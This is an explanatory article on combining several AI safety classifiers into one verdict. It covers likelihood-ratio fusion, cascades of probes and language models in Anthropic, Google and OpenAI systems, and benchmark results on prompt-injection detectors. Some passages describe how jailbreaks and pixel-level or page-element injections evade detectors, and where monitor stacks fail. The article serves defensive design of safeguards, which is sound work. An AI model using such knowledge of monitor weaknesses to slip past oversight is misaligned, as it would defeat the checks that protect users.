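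Recall is especially hard to estimate because attackers change it. If a new jailbreak cuts A's recall from 90% to 30% while B's stays at 60%, the ratio for a flag from B alone rises from 0.61 to 4.2. It passes 1 once A's recall falls below about 83.5%. A system with fixed weights would keep discounting B's flags after they had become useful.

If the classifiers' errors are correlated, the formula counts some of the same evidence twice. In the example with plain and disguised requests, two of the classifiers miss the same 6.8% of harmful requests, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. The absence of a flag from either one is therefore nearly seven times weaker as evidence of safety than the formula implies. Shared false alarms also weaken the evidence from two flags. Two flags from these classifiers have a likelihood ratio of over 2,000 if their false alarms are independent, but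 about 87 if half of each classifier's false alarms coincide with the other's.

Wrong ratios don't affect the combined verdict if they keep the patterns in the right order and on the right side of the threshold. For A and B, a flag from B alone has a ratio of at most 1.1, however their errors overlap, so it is never strong evidence of harm as long as the individual error rates hold. With enough labelled requests, a developer can also measure each pattern's ratio directly, but correlation still limits what any weighting can recover.

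The verdicts in a partitioned stack aren't independent, because each classifier is designed to cover a different risk. A harmful request that triggers the hacking classifier is much less likely to trigger the biology classifier, since most harmful requests involve one risk. Suppose five risks are equally common, and each classifier has 90% recall on its own risk and a 2% false positive rate on everything else. The true likelihood ratio for exactly one flag is about 9.1, but the formula that assumes independence gives 4.4, because it treats the lack of flags from the other four classifiers as evidence of safety. Fusing the verdicts within each risk and then applying the any-flag rule across risks works better.

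Even a perfect fusion rule is limited by the verdicts it receives. *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) derives the weighted sum but warns that the whole system may still not be optimal. Choosing the thresholds together might give better results than setting each one as though its classifier worked alone.

### What happened with real detectors?

*WAInjectBench* compared the any-flag rule with a majority vote on redundant stacks of prompt-injection detectors. It tested five detectors on 991 malicious and 2,707 harmless pieces of text, and another five on 2,022 malicious and 948 harmless images.

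| Rule | Text recall | Text false positives | Image recall | Image false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any flag | 30.8% | 1.70% | 49.8% | 13.8% |
| Best single detector | 27.7% | 0.11% | 38.1% | 0.21% |
| Majority vote | 5.9% | 0% | 1.2% | 0% |

The benchmark paper describes the any-flag rule's false positive rates as "slightly higher" than those of individual detectors. That's fair only when compared with the worst detectors, which had false positive rates of 1.08% for text and 9.3% for images. The any-flag rule had about 15 times as many false alarms as the best single detector on text and 65 times as many on images.

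The text results are detailed enough to work out how many items received each combination of flags. PromptArmor, the best detector, uses GPT-4o to check whether a text contains a malicious instruction. PromptGuard and DataSentinel are models trained to detect injections. KAD prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text, and flags the text if the model fails to repeat the word.

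| Pattern | Malicious, of 991 | Harmless, of 2,707 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two detectors flag | 183 | 0 | no upper limit |
| Only PromptArmor flags | 96 | 3 | 87 |
| Only PromptGuard flags | 18 | 11 | 4.5 |
| Only DataSentinel flags | 8 | 29 | 0.75 |
| Only KAD flags | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| No detector flags | 686 | 2,661 | 0.70 |

DataSentinel corresponds to B in the earlier example. Its flags have a likelihood ratio of about 17 overall, but only 0.75 when no other detector raises a flag, which is hardly different from having no flag. Ignoring the flags that only DataSentinel or KAD raised would remove 32 of the 46 false alarms and lose 8 of the 305 catches. Recall would then be 30.0%, and the false positive rate would be 0.52%.

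Such a rule would probably do somewhat worse on new data, because it would be chosen using these same small counts. The choice also depends on the type of text. Among emails and messages, DataSentinel was the only detector to flag 5 of the 31 malicious items and 6 of the 173 harmless ones, so the ratio of the two rates was above 4.

Two of the five text detectors, KAD and Embedding-T, caught no attacks. This did little harm under the any-flag rule, since KAD added three false alarms and Embedding-T added none. It hurt the majority vote much more, because that rule needed three flags, so all three working detectors had to agree. Of the 58 attacks they agreed on, 56 came from one method, in which a website owner adds a page element telling the agent to type in private information. A two-flag rule would have caught 183 attacks, or 18.5%, still with no false alarms.

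The image detectors show the limits of the any-flag rule more clearly. Adding the other four to the best one caught another 11.6% of the malicious images but also flagged another 13.6% of the harmless ones, so the extra flags have a likelihood ratio of about 0.85. For WebInject, an attack that makes imperceptible changes to a page's pixels, the any-flag rule flagged 12.8% of attacked screenshots and 16.8% of clean ones, so its flags gave no useful warning of the attack.

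The rule did better on product images that attackers had altered to mislead the agent. It caught 28.9% of them, compared with 13.1% for the best single detector on that attack, and flagged 4.4% of harmless embedded images. The average over all attacks therefore depends on which attacks the researchers chose, and a developer who expects a different mix would need to count the patterns again.

### Training a model to combine the verdicts

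A developer can also train a small model to make the final decision from the classifiers' scores. Machine-learning researchers call this stacking, though developers can combine a stack of classifiers without it. The small model might be a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each score. If two classifiers are near copies, it can split the weight between them instead of counting their evidence twice. Adding terms for pairs of classifiers lets it learn that one classifier's flag means more when another flags too.

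With enough representative data, a trained combiner should match or beat the simpler rules, and the developer can move its threshold to trade recall against false positives. But it needs labelled requests that the classifiers didn't train on, because their scores on training examples are often too confident. Ten yes/no verdicts have 1,024 possible patterns, so a few hundred harmful examples leave most patterns untested. Labels from live traffic are also skewed, because reviewers mostly see requests that something has already flagged. The combiner's weights, like those in the likelihood-ratio formula, can also go out of date after a new attack.

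*CorrectGuard* (2026) takes a related approach for a single guard. Some of its versions are language models trained to predict whether the guard's verdict is correct, given the request and the verdict. A combiner could use such estimates to choose which classifier to trust on each request, whereas fixed weights are the same for every request.

Another option is to build classifiers whose scores are suitable for adding. LLaDA-Guard, from *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), compares how plausible a text would be if it were unsafe with how plausible it would be if it were safe, so its score is a type of likelihood ratio. Adding scores from several such guards would still double-count any evidence they share.

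Developers can also choose hard rules by testing them. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that gives an overall safety verdict and also checks for 14 types of harm and 11 jailbreak strategies. A positive result for a harm or a jailbreak can override a "safe" verdict on a prompt, as under the any-flag rule. In tests, the best average F1 score came from combining the overall verdict with the harm results and leaving out the jailbreak results. An extra override can't reduce recall, so the jailbreak results must have added enough false alarms to outweigh any extra catches, at least as measured by F1.

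GLiGuard also marks a model's response as safe whenever it detects a refusal, even if the safety verdict was unsafe. This can remove false alarms on responses that mention a dangerous subject while declining to help, but a harmful answer that looks like a refusal would also be marked safe.

### Rules that link the categories

Categories are often logically connected, but none of these methods encodes the connections explicitly. For example, anything that gives instructions for self-harm is also about self-harm. *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) writes such connections as rules and uses them to combine scores from OpenAI's moderation tool, Llama Guard and ToxicChat-T5. Some rules link a category to the final verdict ("self-harm implies unsafe"), and others link one category to another.

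R²-Guard considers every combination of true and false labels. For each combination, it multiplies the probabilities that the classifiers assign to those labels, then multiplies the result by e^*w* for each rule of weight *w* that the combination obeys. The final probability of harm is the share of the total that belongs to combinations labelled unsafe.

Suppose the classifiers give a 0.8 probability of self-harm but only a 0.4 probability that the text is unsafe overall. The only rule is that self-harm implies unsafe, and it has a weight of 2.

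| Self-harm | Unsafe | Product of probabilities | After the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| No | Yes | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| Yes | No | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.32 | 2.36 |

The two unsafe rows make up 68% of the total, so the rule raises the probability of harm from 0.4 to 0.68. The number of combinations doubles with each new category, so a faster version groups related categories and works through one group at a time.

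Kang and Li compared R²-Guard with the highest-score rule on six datasets, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall and is 1 for a perfect system. The best single guard averaged 0.776, the highest-score rule 0.816 and R²-Guard 0.869. On the hardest dataset, the highest-score rule scored 0.653, less than Llama Guard alone at 0.737. Taking the highest score can therefore make a stack worse than one of its members, perhaps because another member gives high scores to harmless text.

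R²-Guard also flagged an average of 98.7% of prompts under jailbreak attacks, compared with 74.7% for the highest-score rule. All of these prompts were harmful, so a system that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Before the attacks, R²-Guard flagged 100% of the prompts and the highest-score rule flagged 88.3%, which suggests that R²-Guard's scores may simply be higher at the same threshold.

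The training method makes the source of R²-Guard's advantage less clear. In one version, Kang and Li set the rule weights using random, simulated scores and labelled an example unsafe if its highest score exceeded 0.5. This in effect trained R²-Guard to imitate the highest-score rule, yet it did about as well as a version trained on real examples. The gain may come from combining weak evidence across connected categories. Someone also has to write the rules, and R²-Guard can't use a connection that they leave out.

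Later guards have moved much of this reasoning into the model. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, trained guards on 460,000 written reasoning steps, and their 8-billion-parameter version averaged an F1 score almost 21 points above Llama Guard 3's. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) tested whether the reasoning helps by training models on the same data with and without it. Removing the reasoning didn't lower accuracy, and a small guard without it had much higher recall at a strict false positive rate.

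In *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model estimates the probability of facts such as "the request is harmful", and a separate logic program works out what those facts imply under a written policy. PL-Guard acts on the strongest rule, because adding up all the rules would let many weak suspicions produce a high total, as with the 24 categories above. It therefore still uses the highest-score rule at the last step, but applies it to better-organised evidence.

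On 200 harmful prompts, PL-Guard reduced harmful answers from 22.0% to 0.5%, compared with 6.0% for a single language model acting as a judge. On 250 harmless prompts, it led to unnecessary refusals or restrictions 14.4% of the time, compared with 5.2% for the judge. PL-Guard therefore prevented 11 more harmful answers than the judge but caused 23 more unnecessary refusals or restrictions. These results don't establish that PL-Guard's logic is better than the judge, because a stricter judge might have produced the same results.

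### Merging measurements in prenatal screening

Screening for Down's syndrome has used likelihood ratios on a large scale. Doctors measure several markers in the mother's blood and use ultrasound to measure nuchal translucency, the fluid at the back of the fetus's neck. None of these markers is decisive. The screening programme merges them into a single risk instead of giving each one its own threshold.

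The calculation starts with the odds of an affected pregnancy at the mother's age and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of her measurements. If the starting odds are 1 to 1,000 and the measurements are 20 times as common in affected pregnancies as in unaffected ones, the final odds are 1 to 50. The likelihood ratio comes from the joint distribution of all the markers, including their correlations, and this avoids counting overlapping evidence twice.

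The Serum, Urine and Ultrasound Screening Study (SURUSS) compared different sets of markers for Down's syndrome in 47,053 pregnancies, 101 of them affected. *First and second trimester antenatal screening for Down's syndrome* (Wald, Walters and colleagues, 2003) estimated the false positive rate each set would produce when detecting 85% of affected pregnancies.

| Test | Measurements, plus mother's age | False positive rate |
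|---|---|---|
| Nuchal translucency | One ultrasound marker | 20.0% |
| Quadruple | Four blood markers, second trimester | 6.2% |
| Combined | Ultrasound and two blood markers, first trimester | 6.1% |
| Integrated | Ultrasound and five blood markers, both trimesters | 1.2% |

False positives led some women to have invasive diagnostic tests, which can cause a miscarriage. Wald and colleagues estimated that, per 100,000 women screened, these tests would cause the loss of 9 unaffected pregnancies with integrated screening, 44 with the combined test and 45 with the quadruple test.

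If a clinic instead read the combined and quadruple tests separately, each set to detect 85% of affected pregnancies, and followed up any positive result, its false positive rate would be between 6.2% and 12.3%. It would probably also detect more than 85%, so it could use stricter thresholds. The SURUSS comparison doesn't include this policy. The integrated test also uses more measurements than either single-trimester test, so the drop to 1.2% comes from extra information as well as from merging.

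A merged risk has one threshold to adjust. *Distribution of nuchal translucency in antenatal screening for Down's syndrome* revised some of the SURUSS estimates. With ultrasound at 11 weeks and a cut-off of 1 in 50, the integrated test detects 84% of affected pregnancies with a 0.56% false positive rate. Lowering the cut-off to 1 in 300 raises detection to 92% and false positives to 2.7%. At 84% detection, the combined test has a 3.1% false positive rate.

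Cuckle, Malone and colleagues, in *Contingent screening for Down syndrome*, used data from another trial, FASTER, to compare integrated screening with policies that act on early results before deciding whether to collect more. They calculated each woman's risk from the stored data, so they could apply each policy to the same pregnancies.

Detection rates observed directly in screening trials tend to be too high. According to *Prenatal Screening Using Maternal Markers*, some affected pregnancies that screening finds would have miscarried anyway, but researchers never learn about similar pregnancies that screened negative and then miscarried. A developer has a related problem when a stack of classifiers blocks a request, because nobody finds out what the user would have done with the answer.

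All these markers are used to detect the same condition, so the results support merging scores within one risk, but not averaging a biology score with a hacking score. Newer tests, which analyse fetal DNA in the mother's blood, also outperform the merged markers. *A Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of First Trimester Non-Invasive Prenatal Screening for Fetal Trisomies* assumed that these tests detect 99% of Down's syndrome pregnancies, with a total false positive rate of 0.41% for Down's syndrome and two other conditions.

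## Should the checks run together or in sequence?

Most of the rules so far assume that every classifier checks every request. A cascade runs the checks in order. A first stage that uses little compute screens all traffic and sends whatever it flags to a slower, more accurate second stage. The system blocks a request only if the second stage also flags it. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra compute and may cause a short delay, but the user still gets an answer if the second stage clears the request. The first stage can therefore raise many more false alarms than would be acceptable from a classifier that blocks requests on its own.

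The rates of the two stages multiply:

cascade recall = *r*₁ × *r*₂

cascade false positive rate = *f*₁ × *f*₂

Here *r*₁ and *f*₁ are the first stage's recall and false positive rate on all traffic. The second stage's rates are conditional on escalation by the first stage. It flags a share *r*₂ of the escalated harmful requests and a share *f*₂ of the escalated harmless ones.

Suppose the first stage is the earlier stack of five classifiers, which together flag 9.6% of harmless requests. If the second stage clears 98% of those, the cascade blocks 0.19% of harmless requests. If the first stage catches 90% of harmful requests and the second confirms 95% of those, the cascade catches 85.5% of harmful requests. The table applies these rates to a million requests, 100 of them harmful.

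| | Block on any flag | Escalate, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 90 | 85.5 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 96,070 | 1,921 |
| Precision | 0.09% | 4.3% |

The cascade misses 4.5 more harmful requests and spares about 94,000 harmless ones. A developer can often recover the lost recall by lowering the first stage's threshold. In the earlier threshold example, the single classifier blocks 90 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.3, it flags 97 harmful requests and 4,995 harmless ones. If it escalates all of these to the same second stage, the cascade catches 92 harmful requests and blocks about 100 harmless ones, which is better on both counts than the single classifier at 0.5. The estimate for the cascade is slightly optimistic, because the second stage may also miss the seven extra harmful requests.

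When both stages give yes/no verdicts, running them in sequence blocks exactly the same requests as running them side by side and blocking only if both flag, but it uses less compute. If the first stage uses 1 unit of compute per request and the second uses 20, running both on everything uses 21 units per request. The cascade runs the second stage only on the 9.6% of requests that the first escalates, so it averages about 2.9 units. However, an escalated request has to wait for two checks in a row.

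### When the same text fools both stages

The second stage's 98% has to come from tests on escalated text, not ordinary traffic, because the text that reaches the second stage is unusual by design. Suppose the second stage wrongly flags 2% of all harmless requests when it runs alone. The table shows how the result then depends on the correlation between the two stages' false alarms.

| Error correlation on harmless requests | Escalated harmless requests that the second stage flags | Harmless traffic blocked |
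|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.19% |
| 0.1 | 6.3% | 0.60% |
| 0.2 | 10.6% | 1.02% |
| 0.44 (the maximum) | 20.8% | 2.00% |

At a correlation of 0.2, the cascade blocks five times as many harmless requests as we would expect from multiplying the two stages' false-alarm rates. At the maximum correlation, the first stage escalates every harmless request that the second would wrongly flag, so the cascade saves computing but blocks as many harmless requests as the second stage would alone.

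Shared misses are the main problem under the any-flag rule, but they do relatively little harm in a cascade. If the two stages have 90% and 95% recall when tested separately, the cascade catches between 85% and 90% of harmful requests. It reaches 90% when the second stage misses only requests that the first also misses. A developer choosing a second stage should therefore check most carefully whether its false alarms fall on different requests from the first stage's.

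### A probe followed by a language model

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic built for one risk: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a set of written rules that guides how synthetic training data is produced. The paper compares four systems, starting with the previous generation, which used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output.

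The second system replaced this pair with a single, larger classifier that reads the output together with the input. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run. The third system put a smaller model, about one-third the size, in front of an updated version of that classifier. The smaller model passed about 10% of traffic on to the larger one, and the total cost fell to 27.8% of the previous generation's, partly because of newer models and better engineering.

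At that point, the first stage accounted for about 77% of the compute still being used. It used a third of a unit on every exchange, while the second stage used a full unit on only a tenth of them. Escalating fewer exchanges would have saved little, so the next improvement had to come from a first stage that used less compute.

The fourth system uses a linear probe. The main model computes its activations anyway, so the probe only multiplies them by learned weights and adds the results. For one of Google's open models, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this takes about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model. The probe scores the text as the main model writes it and smooths the score over neighbouring tokens, so that a single odd word doesn't trigger it.

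When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, reads the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores are log-odds, so 0 means a 50% chance of harm. Because the final score is a weighted average of the two, the second stage alone doesn't decide the outcome. Suppose the system blocks when the final score is above 0. If the classifier gives −2 (a 12% chance of harm) and the probe gives 4 (98%), the final score is 1.3 and the system blocks. If the probe gives only 1 (73%), the final score is −0.35 and the exchange continues.

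| System | Computing cost, relative to the previous generation | Production traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per 100,000 test attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% | 1.9 |
| Single large classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 0.9 |
| Two language models in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.9 |
| Probe, then probe and language model | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.5 |

The figures for the last system come from a shadow deployment in December 2025, where the classifiers ran on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without affecting the answers. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the combined score would have refused 0.05%. In a million requests, that is about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what reached it. Some of the 500 refused requests may have been harmful, so the false positive rate could be below 0.05%.

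The paper's headline comparison is between a refusal rate of 0.05% and the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for an earlier system. The drop is smaller, from 0.073% to 0.050%, when the comparison is with the researchers' own version of that generation, and the cascade of two language models refused even less. The probe's clearest benefit is therefore that it takes less compute. The apparent gain in robustness is uncertain, because testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts on the last system and five in 569,000 on the one before. If both systems were equally robust, the last one would do at least this well about half the time.

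#### Does a probe make different mistakes?

Cunningham and colleagues also tested the classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get weapons information, and compared how each pair of classifiers ranked the exchanges from least to most suspicious. The probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less than two separate language-model classifiers of different sizes did, although all of them were trained on similar examples. A weighted average of the probe and Haiku scores also stopped more harmful answers than a weighted average of the two language models' scores, which take more computation to run. The researchers chose the weights using the test data, which makes the results look slightly better than they should, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

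This supports the idea that a second classifier adds more when it works from different information. However, two classifiers could rank the blatant requests differently and still miss the same few subtle ones, so agreement in ranking doesn't establish how often both miss. The data also contained only attacks, so it doesn't show how far the classifiers' false alarms overlap, and a cascade depends on that overlap. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the language-model classifiers did. That would be a serious fault in a classifier that blocks on its own, but it matters less in one that escalates.

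### How do Google's and OpenAI's cascades differ?

Anthropic's probe can't stop an answer until the second stage has checked it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested a cascade for cyber misuse that can pass or flag a prompt on the probe's score alone. The system passes prompts that score below a lower threshold and flags those that score above an upper one. It sends only the prompts in between to a language model, whose verdict is final.

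Letting the first stage flag clear cases on its own prevents the second stage from wrongly overruling it, but some false alarms then go unchecked. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.8 in the example above, the first stage would immediately flag 70 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The second stage would read the 4,922 requests that scored between the thresholds, and the cascade would catch about 96 harmful requests and flag 198 harmless ones. Sending everything above 0.3 to the second stage caught 92 harmful requests and flagged 100 harmless ones.

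Kramár and colleagues paired their chosen probe with several of Google's language models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe and Flash had different strengths when tested separately.

| Test | Probe's errors | Flash's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts (false alarms) | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions (false alarms) | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks (misses) | 8.6% | 8.6% |
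| Attacks in very long prompts (misses) | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several messages (misses) | 26.3% | 13.5% |

A cascade that consulted Flash on 8% of prompts had a lower overall error than either of its two checks alone. The researchers also report a cascade that beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, and presumably consulted it even less often. Their error measure weights a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a miss, so a developer more concerned about misses might prefer a different setting.

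Consulting the language model beyond a certain point made the results worse. Where the probe is confident, it may be right more often than the language model, so a second opinion would replace some correct verdicts with wrong ones. The evidence for the best setting is weak because the error bars are wide and mostly overlap. These findings informed the probes that Google now uses to protect Gemini, but the cascade results come from test sets, not live traffic.

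OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a first stage in which fast classifiers check whether a conversation touches on either protected area, cybersecurity or biological and chemical risks. The system uses the any-flag rule for escalation, so a flag from any classifier sends the content to a "safety reasoner", a language model trained to classify responses against a list of threats. This model alone decides whether to block a response, and it blocks the high-risk ones.

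A topic should be easier to recognise than a dangerous purpose. To get past a topic filter, someone has to hide that a request is about biology at all, whereas hiding the intention might be enough to fool a filter that looks for harm. But a topic filter also sends a student's question about cell division to the reasoner, and the extra work this creates depends on how many users discuss these subjects for ordinary reasons.

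GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, the two most capable of the family's three models, have another check for higher-risk uses. Classifiers monitor the model's activations while it writes, and if they detect signs of harmful content, the system pauses the answer until a separate check finishes. A false alarm then briefly delays the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a later and more capable model, also includes classifiers among the production safeguards.

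OpenAI tested the whole GPT-5.6 system on a deliberately difficult set of harmful examples.

| | Biology recall | Cybersecurity recall |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Model's answer | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

The overall figures are higher than both the prompt and answer figures, so they can't be averages. An example presumably counts as caught if the system flags either the prompt or the answer. If so, checking prompts catches about half of the biology examples that the answer check misses, but only about 4% of the cybersecurity ones. If the misses were independent, overall recall in cybersecurity would be about 95%. Checking twice with the same cascade seems to add very little in cybersecurity, although the examples were hard and ordinary misuse may be easier to detect.

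These results don't cover false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards can inconvenience harmless users, and it lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. This limits the harm from the reasoner's mistakes, as Anthropic's fallback does.

### Choosing the next check as the answers come in

A cascade runs its checks in a fixed order, but a developer could instead choose each check based on the previous answers. Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues (2026), in *Circuits of LLM Classifiers*, work out the best way to do this. Their "circuit" starts with an estimate of how likely an item is to be harmful. At each step it either stops and gives the more likely verdict or queries another classifier at added cost.

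Suppose the circuit assigns a request a 30% chance of being harmful. If it stops there, it will label the request harmless and be wrong 30% of the time. It can also query two classifiers, each with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate. Each query carries a penalty equal to 5 percentage points of error.

The first query is worth making because it reduces the expected error from 30% to 10%. If that classifier flags the request, the chance of harm rises to 79%, so stopping there would leave a 21% chance of error. A second query reduces this to 10%, so the circuit makes it too. If the first classifier doesn't flag the request, the chance of harm falls to 4.5%. The circuit then stops, because even a flag from the second classifier would only bring the chance of harm back to 30%, and the verdict would still be "harmless".

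With more classifiers, the calculation has to allow for what each answer might lead to. Khalaf and colleagues use dynamic programming, which starts from the last possible query and works backwards:

value now = the smaller of (error if stopping) and (cost of the best query + average value after its answer)

The value is the lowest achievable total of error and cost. The circuit stops when the first quantity is smaller. The number of combinations triples with each added classifier, because each one may have returned yes, returned no or not run. That is manageable for about eight classifiers but not for dozens.

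The paper proves that any plan that queries several classifiers at once has a one-at-a-time version with the same error and cost. Running checks together is therefore never better on error and cost, but this comparison leaves out delay. A chatbot user may notice four slow checks in a row more than the provider notices the saving.

#### A ceiling set by the pool

No circuit can be more accurate than the best possible rule applied to the verdicts of every classifier in the pool. Good ordering gets close to that ceiling cheaply, but only a better pool can raise it. Khalaf and colleagues also prove a limit on what one more classifier can contribute:

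reduction in the lowest possible error ≤ √(*I*/2)

Here *I* is the information the new verdict adds about the correct answer, beyond the item's text and the existing verdicts, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If *I* is 0.02, the new classifier can reduce the error by at most 10 percentage points. If it always agrees with a classifier already in the pool, *I* is zero, however accurate it is. The same measure can also help choose classifiers. In the four tasks for which the researchers report this test, the best two or three classifiers did about as well as the full pool.

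#### Results on BeaverTails

In one of the seven tasks, the classifiers judged whether model responses to user requests in the BeaverTails dataset were unsafe. The pool contained four general-purpose language models from Google's Gemma family and three from the Qwen family. At nearly every budget, the circuits were more accurate across the tasks than single models, fixed cascades and other ways of choosing a model.

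On BeaverTails, the cheapest model gave the most information for its cost, so the circuit queried it on most items and saved the expensive ones for the largest budgets. The circuit also made more calls on doubtful items. With an average budget of a fifth of the cost of one call to the most expensive model, it averaged 1.77 calls per item when its initial guess disagreed with most of the models and 0.95 when they agreed. It made no calls on some items because a small model trained on labelled examples had already made a confident guess from the text.

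These tests gave equal weight to recall on harmful items and accuracy on harmless ones, but the basic method counts every error the same, which would work badly on live traffic. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, a circuit can be right 99.99% of the time by querying nothing and letting everything through. A developer would have to give misses much more weight before using this method as a safeguard.

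#### Independent on one prompt, correlated across many

The calculation assumes that the classifiers answer independently once the prompt is fixed. This can be true even if they share errors across prompts, as described earlier. Khalaf and colleagues ran eight classifiers 100 times each on 20 BeaverTails prompts. For repeated answers to a single prompt, correlations between classifiers ranged from −0.10 to 0.15, but they rose as high as 0.69 when the researchers pooled all the prompts. Only one prompt failed a test of full independence, which is what chance alone would produce.

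The classifiers' errors are correlated across prompts because some prompts are harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. On a fixed prompt, separate calls to language models are almost guaranteed to give independent answers, because each call samples its words separately. Independent classifiers can still all miss the same request. If eight of them each have a 5% chance of flagging a well-disguised request, all eight miss it 66% of the time. A probe, or any other classifier that always gives the same score to the same prompt, has no randomness to average out, so running it again adds nothing.

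A real circuit estimates how hard a prompt is from its text and updates the estimate as the classifiers answer, which lets it account for some of the difficulty they share. On new prompts, its predictions of how often the classifiers would err together were close to the measured values for six tasks and somewhat too low for the smallest. But those prompts resembled the training data. A harmful request in a new disguise might look like a familiar request that is easy and harmless, and the circuit would then stop early with high confidence. Querying more classifiers might not help, because on prompts that most of them got wrong, further answers tended to reinforce the error.

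### What HIV testing has that AI systems lack

HIV diagnosis is a cascade with a better second stage. Laboratories in the United States usually begin with a blood test for antibodies to the virus and for one of its proteins. If the result is positive, they run a different antibody test, which also distinguishes the two main types of the virus. If that test doesn't confirm the first result, they test for the virus's genetic material.

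Suppose 100 people in 100,000 have HIV, and the first test detects all of them but gives a positive result for 0.2% of the others. About 200 uninfected people would test positive, so only a third of the positive results would be right. If the second test wrongly confirmed 1% of those 200, two would remain, and 98% of the confirmed results would be right. Doctors can act on the cascade's diagnosis even though the base rate is low, as it is for harmful requests.

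Like any other cascade, the sequence misses cases that the first stage wrongly clears. Someone infected two weeks ago may test negative at the first stage and get no further tests, so doctors who suspect a very recent infection order the genetic test straight away. A developer could similarly send all requests from a suspicious account directly to the second stage.

The genetic test is so useful because it looks for the virus itself, while the antibody tests look for the body's response to it. Something in a healthy person's blood that causes a false positive on an antibody test is unlikely to cause one on the genetic test. AI systems seldom have a second test that draws on such different evidence. A second classifier usually judges the same words as the first, or activations that come from those words, and neither can observe what the user will do with the answer. A human reviewer has more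 time but often no better evidence, and two virologists may disagree about whether a set of instructions is dangerous. The second stage's error rates are also hard to measure, because the labels depend on the same kind of judgment.

For a few risks, a developer can get closer to a definitive test. A program can compare a suspected password leak with the real password, and a security team can run suspected exploit code on an isolated machine. Nobody can safely test instructions for making a pathogen more contagious.

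## Is one broad classifier better than many narrow ones?

A developer could use one classifier that checks for every risk at once instead of combining the verdicts of several narrow ones. Cancer researchers face a similar choice between new blood tests that look for a single cancer and those that look for a signal many cancers share.

*Estimating the Burden of False Positives and Implementation Costs* (Madhavan, Hackshaw and colleagues, 2025) modelled one year of screening for 100,000 American adults aged 50 to 79. In one scenario, women took ten single-cancer tests and men took seven. In the other, everyone took one test that covered all ten cancers. Both scenarios added these tests to existing screening, which left 473 cancers to find.

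| | Separate tests | One broad test |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 87% | 63% |
| False positive rate of each test | 11% | 0.5% |
| Cancers found | 412 | 298 |
| False alarms | 93,289 | 497 |
| People with a false alarm | 62,167 | 497 |
| Precision | 0.44% | 38% |
| Total cost | $329 million | $98 million |

The separate tests find 114 more cancers, with about 814 extra false alarms for each additional cancer. Following up false alarms accounts for $243 million of the tests' total cost.

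The assumed error rates produce most of this gap. The average person takes 8.5 separate tests, and each is assumed to have 22 times the false positive rate of the broad test. Multiplying the two gives 187, almost exactly the ratio between 93,289 and 497. Correlation between the tests' errors would change the number of people affected but not the total number of false alarms. The model's figure for people affected matches the formula for independent errors.

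Madhavan and colleagues took the 11% from mammography, roughly the middle of the 5% to 15% range for approved screening tests. They based the broad test on Galleri, a blood test already on sale. GRAIL, which makes Galleri, funded the study, and five of the six authors were current or former employees. The inputs favour the sponsor's product, though this doesn't make the arithmetic wrong.

The comparison also puts the separate tests at a disadvantage by giving all of them to everyone, a scenario that Madhavan and colleagues concede may be extreme. Existing American screening, which offers lung scans only to people with a history of heavy smoking, has a precision of 2.2% in the same model, five times that of the separate tests. They didn't model separate tests limited to people at high risk. They argue that such a programme would miss too many cancers, since screening only smokers misses between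 a third and more than half of lung cancers.

### What if the narrow tests were stricter?

The separate tests would each need a false positive rate of about 0.059% to raise no more than 497 false alarms in total. They would then beat the broad test if their recall at that rate stayed above 63%. The study doesn't include this scenario, so we would have to assume how recall falls as the threshold rises to know whether they would.

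A common one is that scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for people with the cancer and one for people without it. For a test with 87% recall and an 11% false positive rate, the centres of the curves must be 2.35 standard deviations apart. Every other setting follows from that:

recall = Φ(2.35 − *z*)

Here *z* is how far the threshold lies above the centre of the healthy curve, in standard deviations, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point.

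| False positive rate of each narrow test | Recall | Cancers found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 87% | 412 | 93,289 | 0.44% |
| 5% | 76% | 360 | 42,400 | 0.84% |
| 1% | 51% | 240 | 8,500 | 2.8% |
| 0.5% | 41% | 195 | 4,200 | 4.4% |
| 0.059% | 19% | 88 | 497 | 15% |

Stricter thresholds remove most of the false alarms, but on this assumption the narrow tests still find fewer cancers than the broad test. With false alarms held equal, they find 88 and the broad test finds 298.

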